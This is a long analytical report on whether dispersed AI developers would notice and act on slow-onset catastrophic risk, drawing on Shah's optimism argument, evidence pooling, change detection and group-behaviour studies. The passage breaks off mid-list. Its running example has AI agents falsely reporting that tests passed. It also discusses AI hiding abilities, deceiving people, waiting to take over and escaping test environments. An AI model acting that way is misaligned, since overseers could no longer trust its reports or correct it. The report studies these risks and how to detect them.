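# Dispersed AI developers, partial evidence and shared catastrophic risk

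## The question, and the argument that dispersed actors will cope

A few companies train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, other firms put them to use, and evaluators, insurers and government agencies monitor them, some more closely than others. Each organisation knows its own systems far better than anyone else's. Yet some of the dangers that researchers discuss, including a loss of human control over AI, would affect all of these organisations and everyone else. It is an open question whether the organisations would together notice such a danger as it built up and act on it in time.

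Suppose five laboratories each use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write and test software. In each laboratory, a handful of the many thousands of logs record an agent reporting that a test passed when it never ran the test. One laboratory blames a logging error and another a bad batch of training data. Two more note the problem but don't investigate, because their agents pass every formal evaluation. The fifth investigates, finds four clear cases, and cannot tell whether that is more than chance would produce. All five agents have the same fault, but nobody has the combined logs that might reveal it.

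In this report, an *actor* is an organisation that develops, tests, deploys, insures or regulates AI and makes its own decisions. Evidence about a danger is *dispersed evidence* when each actor holds only part of it. A *slow-onset risk* is a danger that grows gradually, with early signs too weak for one observer to be sure of. A *shared hazard* is a chance of catastrophe that one actor's conduct raises and all actors bear. For example, a laboratory that deploys the faulty agent widely raises the risk to the other four as well as to itself.

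A slow-onset risk develops in stages that give warning. "Slow" refers here more to the stages than to the time they take, so people may still have little time. If a system twice as capable as a person is followed by one three times and then four times as capable, observers have something to examine at each stage. If a system instead went from below human ability to far above it within a week, the laboratories would have no early signs to compare and would gain nothing by pooling their evidence.

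### The optimistic argument in four premises

Rohin Shah made a case for optimism in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, now heads Google DeepMind's team on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those who worked on the problem out of concern for the distant future. About five months later, he summarized his reasoning in his *Alignment Newsletter* as "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them". He expected this because no developer would choose to make an AI whose goals conflict with ours.

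Shah did not number his premises, but the argument rests on four:

1. Problems appear in a weak form before they appear in a catastrophic one.
2. Somebody will see the weak form.
3. Nobody wants the catastrophe.
4. Those who see the problem can act on it in time.

Shah put most weight on gradual development. He expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways before they could fail in unsurvivable ones, and said he would be very surprised if an AI deceived humanity to the point of extinction without anyone having caught a lesser deception earlier. This requires ability to rise in steps and faults to show at the lower steps in a form that people can recognise. The argument would fail if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to succeed, or if the fault arose only above some level of ability. The founder of the nonprofit Resolution, interviewed by Tom Reed in June 2026, expected a "phase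 shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If that shift changed how faults show themselves, earlier systems would be a poor guide to how later ones might fail.

Shah thought people would notice the weak form, because an AI that hid information would prompt an investigation. He also guessed that stronger systems would be easier to inspect because they would come to use human concepts, such as deception or cause, though he called this point a lot sketchier. Someone still has to look where the sign appears and recognise it. Observers could explain it away, and Shah granted that people might be unable to tell deliberate concealment from an ordinary failure.

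The claim that nobody wants the catastrophe looks like the safest of the four. Extinction would be as bad for AI developers as for everyone else, and Shah inferred that racing is a bad trade for each developer, who gains a little more power over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction. He took caution by all developers to be the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no player gains by changing course alone. This requires each developer to consider the potential loss large and to believe the risk is real. The argument could fail if the prize for winning were big enough, or if the risk were real but not everyone agreed that it was, a case Shah singled out in his newsletter. In replies to readers, he said that a week of talks with governance researchers had made him less optimistic about competitive pressure, though he remained optimistic overall.

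Finally, Shah expected researchers to correct the cause of a failure, not just patch the symptoms and redeploy. He knew that others disagreed but could not say why. His example was fairness, which attracted a great deal of research after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits exceeded the harm. Fairness is therefore a limited precedent, since it shows a research field taking up a known problem when nobody had to stop deployment. For a catastrophic danger, the people who see the problem need a remedy and the authority to apply it before the danger matures, and the premise fails if one organisation has the knowledge and another has the authority.

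The "we" in Shah's sentence treats the research community as a single observer. This was nearly true for fairness problems, because outsiders could test many systems and publish their findings. In the case of the five laboratories, nobody sees the overall pattern, although somebody sees each sign. Whether "somebody will see it" is true then depends on what counts as seeing, which Shah's argument as stated leaves open.

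### What Shah holds now

Shah repeated the core of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin, speaking for himself and not for Google. They recorded it in December 2025, before the AI agent incidents of 2026, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, released it in June 2026. Shah had found no convincing argument that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals its developers never intended, was the default outcome. He thought it plausible enough to justify working on it, and he still expected developers to foresee and address many of the problems.

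Google DeepMind's procedures rely on gradual progress. The company sets the alarm level of its tests for dangerous abilities below the point at which it would consider a model dangerous. If last month's model scored under the alarm level, the company can treat the next one as safe in that respect without a fresh test before release, on the assumption that its ability will not have risen that far. Shah makes an exception for a model's inclinations, because small changes late in training can alter how a model tends to behave. A claim of safety that relies on good behaviour therefore needs a check before release. The fault in the five laboratories is one of inclination, since the agents can run the tests and sometimes do not, so smooth growth in ability would give less reassurance about it.

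Shah also attached conditions that were less prominent in 2019. At some point AI systems will become strong enough to take over, and safety methods that worked before that point will have to work after it. An AI that knew when that point would come might wait until then to try. Shah took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because his original worry was how people could oversee systems whose reasoning they cannot follow, and he did not think that problem had arrived yet. He was more hopeful about spotting trouble early by monitoring models' reasoning, much of which they currently write out in ordinary language. He guessed that developers would be able to do this for another four or five years.

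Coping also depends on having enough time to respond. Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it, but not relative to calendar time. Once AI systems do much of the research, stages that used to take years could take far less time. He thinks technical safety research can speed up too, because it resembles work on making models more capable and the same AI systems could do both. He is much less sure that governments could or would use AI to speed up their own work, and said he did not know what to do about that.

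Shah's account of how companies act has also become more detailed. A model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a change that improves safety can damage something unrelated, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah said that his colleagues care, but he advised outsiders to think of companies as apathetic and to bring them a precise proposal with evidence that it will not hurt anything else. His own team advises on whether to release a model, but the chief executive makes the final decision. An earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, made the similar point that having a known method of making AI safe is not enough, because managers must also choose the right method and have the practical skill to apply it. In 2019 the open question about action was whether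 researchers would bother to fix causes, and by the later interview it was whether a large company can make the fix even when its researchers want to.

Others reject the optimistic conclusion. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens its list with the claim that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", although its author says he left out the hedges he would normally add. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike makes a narrower objection. He accepts that alignment may be solvable but insists that people still have to do the work.

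### Noticing and acting

A group notices a danger when its members collectively form a well-founded belief that the danger is real, and it acts when enough of them change what they do. The five laboratories might all be willing to withdraw a faulty agent and still keep it running, because none is sure of the fault. A group can also know of a danger and carry on. A reader who commented on Shah's newsletter gave the example of the energy industry, saying that many firms ignored or played down warnings about the future risks of their products. The reader feared that large profits and disagreement among experts would make AI risk controversial in the same way.

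Shah replied that a climate catastrophe does not affect the heads of energy companies much personally, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. This is a good answer for extinction but a weaker one for harms that arrive late or fall on other people. Shah agreed with the same reader that, other things being equal, risks that spare people now alive are more likely to happen, since people would care less about them.

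Another reader described a case in which action lagged well behind awareness. Generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator popular in the 2010s, produced convincing pictures but left out whole classes of image in their training data. By this reader's account, individual researchers took a while to notice the problem, the whole field took longer to learn of it, and attempts to fix it came later still and were only partial remedies. Shah answered that researchers accept such patches where the results do not immediately matter, and that perhaps they had only wanted good-looking pictures. The case is one reader's recollection and the stakes were low, so it is weak evidence of how developers would treat a danger to life. It does show that a field can take a long time to respond to a problem after someone first notices it, with delays at more than one stage.

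Shah relies on common knowledge to close the gap, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a visible but survivable failure made it common knowledge that a certain kind of AI might well destroy the world, he expected developers not to build it until they had solved the problem. He added that they would need to agree roughly on the size of the risk. He made a similar point to 80,000 Hours about a worldwide pause in AI development, saying that by far the biggest obstacle is the lack of agreement that AI would take over, and that good scientific evidence would do most to remove that obstacle. He doubts that such evidence will come, because he thinks the danger probably does not exist.

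Much therefore depends on which evidence reaches people. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on what had changed their minds about safety, and Shah recalls that all but one named some improvement in what AI could do. Anyone can observe such an improvement once a company releases the model, but far fewer people can see a few odd entries in a laboratory's internal logs.

Failures of noticing and failures of acting also call for different remedies. Sharing logs would help laboratories that are willing to stop but unsure of the fault. It would not help those that already know of the fault and keep the agent running, which might need a rule that binds them all at once. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He believes that political will for international coordination and large investment in safety work could bring the existential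 risk from misalignment down to 7%.

### Two dangers with a slow onset

Shah's 90% estimate covered only AI that works against humans in pursuit of its own goals. It left out another danger, which he told AI Impacts "still seems totally possible". In this scenario, people slowly cede power to AI systems that do things better than they could and never try to deceive anyone, until the systems run the entire economy and people have little say in it.

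Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and audiences. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less, and people lose the informal influence that being needed gave them. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, for instance when firms that no longer depend on staff use their wealth to shape policy, until the change becomes practically irreversible. Weak forms of the problem would be visible early and in many places. But an employer who replaces a department sees a saving rather than a sign of danger, and each organisation can want the next step without wanting the eventual outcome. The evidence about the whole is scattered among employers, ministries and broadcasters who have no particular reason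 to compare it.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable AI, with an accumulative one, in which AI contributes to many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyber-attacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Evidence about this danger would be divided by subject as well as by organisation, with security firms holding one part and election officials another. The accumulative case also doesn't fit well with the idea that a catastrophe first appears in a weak form. Different problems would appear first, each with its own specialists, and each could be under tolerable control while their combined effect grew worse.

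## Evidence that is conclusive only when combined

Each of the five laboratories with the faulty agent is right to doubt its finding when it has only its own evidence, but the five findings together can still be strong evidence. *Pooling* means combining the evidence of several actors into one judgement. The strength of that judgement depends on how strong each piece of evidence is and whether the findings are independent.

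### How weak findings add up

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose that a search of the logs would find suspicious entries in 40% of laboratories if the agents had a common fault, and in 20% if they did not, because logging errors happen anyway. A laboratory that finds suspicious entries then has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

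Evidence changes the odds of a danger, meaning the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A laboratory that gave the fault a 5% chance before searching its logs started with odds of 1 to 19. Its finding doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of 9.5%. Few managers would withdraw a profitable product on that basis. But if the five laboratories' findings are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. That makes the odds 32 to 19, a probability of 63%. With ten laboratories, the probability would be 98%.

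Pooling can also reassure people. If one laboratory searches and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, which on its own lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 3.8%. If all five find nothing, the chance falls to 1.2%. The pool has to include these clean results, because counting only the suspicious ones would overstate the chance of a fault.

The laboratories also need to exchange more than their conclusions. If their safety leads compared only those, each would report 9.5%, and the agreement would seem to confirm that the risk was low. Averaging the five figures would also give 9.5%. To reach 63%, someone has to know that all five laboratories started at 5% and that each raised its estimate for a separate reason.

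The multiplication fails when the findings have a common source. Suppose all five laboratories ran the same test on the same data and so were bound to get the same result. Five suspicious results would then be as probable as one, 40% with the fault and 20% without it, and the pooled ratio would still be 2. The chance of a fault would stay at 9.5% however many laboratories repeated the test. If the findings were independent, the probability of five suspicious results would be about 1% with the fault and 0.03% without it, which gives the ratio of 32.

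In practice, findings often partly overlap. If two of the five laboratories had bought the same test from one supplier and run it on the same data, there would be only four independent findings, and the chance of a fault would be 46%. Whoever pools the results therefore needs to know how each laboratory got them. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews research on how groups process information spread among their members, and concludes that groups tend to do worse when their members are highly correlated. Discussion can help people find better answers, but it can also make their views less independent.

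Pooling evidence changes a laboratory's decision only if its threshold for acting lies between its own estimate of the risk and the pooled estimate. A laboratory that would withdraw an agent at a 5% chance of catastrophe does not need anyone else's logs, and a 5% threshold is easy to defend for a danger of that size. Pooling matters most for laboratories that want a fault to be probable before they recall an agent.

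### How long it takes to notice

When a risk develops slowly, observers have to decide every month whether they have enough evidence, and each decision is another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians study this problem as sequential change detection. They assume that a process behaves normally until some unknown moment and differently afterwards, and they look for the rule that detects the change soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

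A standard rule is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

this month's total = last month's total + log of this month's likelihood ratio, or zero if that sum is negative

The total rises with evidence of a change and falls with evidence against it, but never below zero. Years of normal results therefore cannot offset later evidence of a change. The observer raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

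Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the test with a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th number. The rise is too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112. An older method, the Shewhart chart, judges each observation by itself and ignores the earlier evidence. This loss matters most when the change is small. A laboratory loses evidence in much the same way if it stops investigating each odd log before the next one arrives.

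For the best possible rule, the average delay before detection is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(mean time to a false alarm) ÷ information gained per period

The information gained is the average log likelihood ratio per period after the change, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a laboratory gains 0.05 nats a month, so that a typical month multiplies the odds of a fault by about 1.05, and that it accepts one false alarm per 1,000 months. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and dividing that by 0.05 gives a delay of about 138 months, or more than eleven years. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2014) gives the formula for several independent observers, whose information adds up. Together the five laboratories gain 0.25 nats a month, so they would notice the fault after about 28 months.

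This formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and here it overstates both delays. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Moustakides, 2012) gives exact expressions for the delay when evidence arrives continuously. With the same numbers, these yield about 60 months for one laboratory and 18 for five. Pooling would still bring detection forward by about three and a half years, but detection would be a little over three times faster instead of five times, because the pooled total fluctuates more and needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

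Both calculations assume that the fault appears all at once and stays the same size, but a slow-onset risk grows. Suppose instead that each laboratory's monthly evidence starts at zero and grows by 0.001 nats each month. One laboratory would gather the 6.9 nats it needs in about 117 months, and five pooling their evidence would take about 52. Pooling saves a smaller share of the time here because the early months contain little evidence for anyone. It would still let the laboratories catch the fault when its monthly signs were less than half as strong as they would be by the time one laboratory caught it alone.

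All of these figures also depend on someone specifying in advance how the logs would look with and without the fault. The five laboratories have not done that, so their real delay could be much longer.

### What is lost when observers report only an alarm

Companies may be unwilling to share their logs. As a compromise, each could run its own test and tell the others only when the test raises an alarm. Engineers have studied this arrangement in sensor networks that lack the bandwidth or battery power to send all their data to a central computer.

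The simplest policy is to act on the first alarm from any sensor. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2012) compares this policy with others in simulations of 100 sensors, with each policy set to give about one false alarm per 5,000 periods. The table shows the average number of periods each policy took to detect a change of 0.7 standard deviations.

| Sensors that the change reaches | Act on the first alarm | Add up all the evidence | Add it up, expecting about 10 sensors to be affected |
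|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 213.7 | 59.4 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 38.8 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 15.7 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Acting on the first alarm takes almost six times as long as adding up the evidence when the change reaches all 100 sensors, but adding up is far slower when the change reaches only one, because noise from the other 99 obscures the signal. How many sensors the change must reach before adding up is faster depends on the set-up. In the simulations in *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), adding up was already faster than relying on the single highest reading when the change reached three sensors. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) supports acting on the first alarm when the change reaches the sensors at different times.

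Full pooling is therefore not always best. If a fault is confined to one laboratory, pooling its evidence with the others' clean logs can hide the fault, so that laboratory should report it at once. If all five agents have the same faint fault, pooling detects it much sooner. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of fault to expect. That is a reason to prefer a compromise like the one in the last column, which came fairly close to the best result at both extremes.

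Mei's *Information bounds and quickest change detection in decentralized decision systems* proposes waiting until every observer's alarm is on at the same time. Banerjee and Veeravalli explain that the delay under this rule approaches the delay with full pooling as false alarms become ever rarer, even though the observers send only a yes or a no. But the rule requires each of five equal observers to set its alarm at a fifth of the threshold that a central office would use. In the example above, the central threshold is 6.9, and a fifth of that is about 1.4, or a likelihood ratio of 4. By the same approximation, a laboratory acting alone would wait for a ratio of 1,000. If laboratories speak up only when their own evidence has convinced them, most of the benefit of pooling disappears.

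Even with the right thresholds, the rule performs less well in practice than in theory. In simulations that Tartakovsky and Veeravalli published in 2008, sensors that sent only their own decisions did worse than sensors that sent a one-bit summary of each observation, unless false alarms were unreasonably rare. Fellouris and Moustakides add that the rule can do especially badly with many sensors.

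In their own solution, each observer sends a short message whenever its running total has risen or fallen by a set amount. A central office adds up the messages and applies the cumulative-sum test to the result. They prove that the loss of speed compared with full pooling can stay within a fixed limit, and their simulations suggest that messages of a few bits are enough. Laboratories could keep their logs private while losing little speed, as long as they reported evidence in both directions as it built up.

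### Facts that only one person knows

Unlike sensors, which send whatever message their designers chose, people in a meeting decide for themselves what to mention, and they tend to mention facts that everyone already has. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) by asking groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president, one of whom had more good points than the others. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points, so a rival tended to look better, although the four members together had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

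When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the facts among members. Members could have assembled all the facts by talking, but they spent much of the discussion on facts they had in common and on points in favour of the candidate they already preferred.

Chance alone makes widely known facts more likely to come up in discussion. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance, because any of them might raise it. People are also more likely to repeat a fact someone else has raised if they already knew it.

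Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether members met in person or communicated by computer.

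The experiments were short, the stakes were low, and the researchers had arranged the facts to mislead. A safety team that suspected a common fault would probably ask other laboratories about it directly. The experiments are a better guide to meetings where nobody has thought to ask. Representatives of the five laboratories would all know the latest public test results and could easily spend the meeting discussing them, without anyone mentioning the few odd log entries that one engineer at each company knew about.

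### Disasters that incubate

The sociologist Barry Turner found that facts were similarly scattered before real accidents. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he analysed the reports of British public inquiries and argued that disasters have an incubation period, often of years, in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up. Much of the relevant information already exists during this period, but different organisations hold different parts of it, and people overlook it among other business or interpret it to fit what they already believe. Then some event sets off the disaster and shows how wrong those beliefs were.

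One of Turner's cases was a collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was moving slowly over a level crossing when an express train hit it, killing eleven people. The crossing had automatic half-barriers, which were then fairly new in Britain. Trains could arrive 24 seconds after the warning began, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. The railway knew the warning time, and the haulage company knew how slowly its vehicle moved. A roadside notice told drivers of exceptionally large or slow loads to telephone the signalman, but neither the crew nor the police escort did so. Just over a year earlier, a train had narrowly missed another of the company's vehicles at a similar crossing. The company and the railway exchanged letters about it, but the problem was not fixed as a result.

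Anyone could have seen the danger at Hixon without statistics by comparing 24 seconds with a minute, but the people planning the journey did not make the comparison. Turner's method is weaker because he worked backwards from disasters. Investigators know afterwards which facts mattered, but before the accident those facts were mixed in with many that did not. His cases also can't show how often organisations have scattered warnings of this kind without an accident following.

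### When the danger lies in the combination

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a harder case, in which neither party would find anything wrong with its own work. It concerns "prepotent" AI, their term for AI that would transform the world in a way people could not stop. Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine learning development online but is not prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about it, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Nobody has coordinated any effort to make the resulting system safe for humans, and Critch and Krueger think it relatively likely to be unsafe.

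Multiplying likelihood ratios would not reveal the danger here. Group A could test its system thoroughly and correctly find that it lacked the ability, while Group B's algorithm would be harmless by itself. Each group's evidence would have a ratio of about 1, so multiplying the ratios would leave an initial risk estimate of 5% at about 5%. The multiplication rule assumes that each finding can be weighed separately, but here the danger comes from combining a system that can adopt outside code with code that supplies the ability it lacks. An expert might notice this by looking at both designs, but could not from the two groups' risk estimates alone.

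A cumulative-sum test might not give any early warning either. Group A's system could appear normal until it adopted the algorithm, and then change greatly and suddenly. This would be an exception to Shah's expectation that problems appear in a weak form before a catastrophic one.

Critch and Krueger present the case as a possibility, not a prediction. Elsewhere they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to competing parties' use of trading algorithms. The crash is a real example of separately owned systems causing harm by interacting, though prices soon recovered and no algorithm gained a new ability from another.

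To avoid uncoordinated development of this kind, they call for careful and widely respected assessments of public algorithms and hardware, including what people could build by combining them. Otherwise, they warn, "AI pollution" could build up, much as carbon emissions continue when countries follow their own economic incentives. Complete assessments would be difficult. A hundred public components form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form almost half a million, not counting larger groups, so assessors would have to guess which combinations were worth testing.

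Group A has an advantage over an outside assessor because the dangerous combination forms inside its own system. Group A might see the new ability appear if it retested the system whenever the system took in outside code. That would work only if the system did not hide the ability, and Critch and Krueger warn that some systems may come to obscure what they can do.

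## How groups read, or miss, a gradual warning

The five laboratories keep their logs private, but each can see that the other four are still selling their agents. A manager with a few odd log entries may find that reassuring, because four competent rivals would presumably have stopped if they had found something serious. This inference is reasonable, but it can mislead the whole group.

### Copying conduct without seeing the evidence

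Economists call the result an information cascade. Two papers described it in 1992: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B, when all of them initially think A is slightly more likely to be better. Ninety-nine then get private tips that B is better, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. The second person realises that the two tips cancel out, and so chooses A based on the initial belief. Everyone else does the same, leaving B empty.

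The same could happen to laboratories. Suppose that two thirds of laboratories find worrying evidence if the fault is real and one third do if it is not, so worrying evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. The rest find reassuring evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of one half. Each laboratory initially puts the chance of a fault at 50%. It withdraws its agent if its estimate rises above 50%, and follows its own evidence if the estimate is exactly 50%. The laboratories decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

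1. The first laboratory finds reassuring evidence. Its estimate falls to 33% and it carries on.
2. The second infers what the first found. Its own evidence is also reassuring, so its estimate falls to 20% and it carries on.
3. The third finds worrying evidence. Set against two reassuring findings, this leaves its estimate at 33%, and it carries on too.
4. The fourth also finds worrying evidence. It knows that the third would have carried on whatever it found, so it learns nothing from the third's decision. Its estimate is 33% as well.

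The fifth laboratory is in the same position as the fourth. If its evidence is also worrying, the group has three worrying findings and two reassuring ones, which put the chance of a fault at 67%. All five would withdraw their agents if they pooled their evidence, but instead they carry on. Another hundred laboratories with worrying evidence would also carry on. Under these rules, when the fault is real, a long line of laboratories ends up carrying on 20% of the time. If they pooled their evidence, they would almost never make this mistake.

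A cascade is also fragile, because however many laboratories have carried on, their conduct reflects only the first two findings. One published finding with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be enough to make the next laboratory's decision depend on its own evidence again. Rivals would also learn more from a laboratory's conduct if they could see degrees of caution, such as added checks or a slower release. However, the model assumes that everyone knows how little the later decisions reveal. A manager who believed that all four rivals had investigated would feel safer still, even if some of them had not.

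### The smoke-filled room

In a cascade, people reason correctly from what others do. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied a less rational kind of group behavior in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
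| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone in 38% of groups (three of eight) |

If students in groups of three had each acted as they would have alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups. Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. The first person in a group took more than twenty seconds, compared with about five for students working alone, according to a psychology textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College.

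The students who stayed put told the researchers they had not thought it was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room. One likely cause is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their own doubts and assumes from the others' calm that nobody else has any.

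Fear of embarrassment could produce this pattern by itself, as Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, show with a simple model. A person who steps in feels proud if nobody objects and ashamed if anybody does. If each of N other people has a chance r of objecting, the chance that at least one of them does is:

s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Someone who feels shame twice as strongly as pride will act only if s is below one third. With r at 15%, s is 28% when two others are present and 39% when three are, so adding the third person is enough to stop them from acting. The effect grew when Ng and Clifton let the people in the model learn from experience, because those who met with disapproval stopped acting and never found out whether others would have welcomed their action the next time.

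Groups do better when the danger is plain. Ng and Clifton note that the effect shrinks or reverses when the danger is clear and witnesses can help. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of videos of real public conflicts in which bystanders stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more of them were present. The early signs of a slow-onset risk are more like the smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment than a street fight. But that experiment tested only eight groups of strangers with no stake in the outcome, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often companies would stay silent.

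### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the experiment to AI in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, yet people leave when they hear the alarm and stay seated when they see the smoke. He attributed this to common knowledge. Once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for artificial general intelligence, only signs whose meaning people could always dispute.

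Yudkowsky's main reason was that even leading experts fail to see breakthroughs coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, so they can judge little from that difficulty about how close they are. Achievements also become less impressive once a machine manages them, because people often learn that they took less intelligence than expected. Yudkowsky was writing about when such AI would arrive rather than how it would behave, but the same kind of argument can be made about the odd log entries.

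Katja Grace (2021), the founder of AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms rarely work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed seated even while an alarm was ringing. She thought that when alarms do empty a building, it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or are backed by an authority who will insist that people leave. People more often escape danger by gradually becoming more concerned. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Many people came to worry about climate change, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, though Grace could find no single moment when worrying about any of them became respectable.

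She accepted that shame about looking frightened slows this process, and she did not think the process was obviously adequate for AI. But she denied that the shame paralyses people. Yang and Sandberg cite experiments that give her view some support. In these, a committed minority of about 25% could get a whole group to change a social convention. But people in a laboratory game lose nothing by changing a convention, so the threshold for a profitable industry could be quite different.

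The disagreement is largely about timing. Grace's examples show that ambiguous evidence can build into widespread concern, which counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's argument, but they don't show that concern will grow faster than the danger. Grace also pointed out that people make fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance, while safe and with no risk of embarrassment, how much smoke should trigger the alarm and what everyone must do when it sounds. Laboratories could likewise agree in advance on which findings would require them to stop.

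### Why gradual change gets less reaction than a shock

Observers often judge the present against the recent past. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this habit "shifting baseline syndrome", after noticing that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so the loss over several generations looked small to each of them. If an agent's false test reports rose by 5% a month, a laboratory that compared each month only with the one before would see little change, although the number would more than triple in two years.

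Repairs can also hide a trend. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe and changed the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, according to the supplement, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model. Shah had expected researchers to fix the causes. A developer that fixes only the symptom also removes the evidence that would have shown others, or its own staff a year later, that the cause was still there.

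A third process can affect people who do investigate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On the second space shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so engineers at NASA and its contractor studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable. O-rings were damaged on later flights too, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement. In January 1986 a joint failed after a freezing night, and the seven people aboard *Challenger* died. Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules while gradually accepting more damage as normal. AI laboratories could likewise come to accept agents that occasionally fake a test, if no customer is harmed.

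According to the supplement, public attention will probably fade for similar reasons. An AI's first attempt to escape from a test environment would make the news, but a slightly more capable attempt a few months later would seem familiar and get less attention.

### What a warning shot would need

A *warning shot* is a visible, survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. In principle it could do what gradual signs fail to do and give everyone the same fact at the same moment. In 2026, advocates of a halt to frontier AI development listed what such an event would need in order to bring about effective restraint:

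1. It is likely to happen at all.
2. It happens early enough for people to prevent the larger catastrophe.
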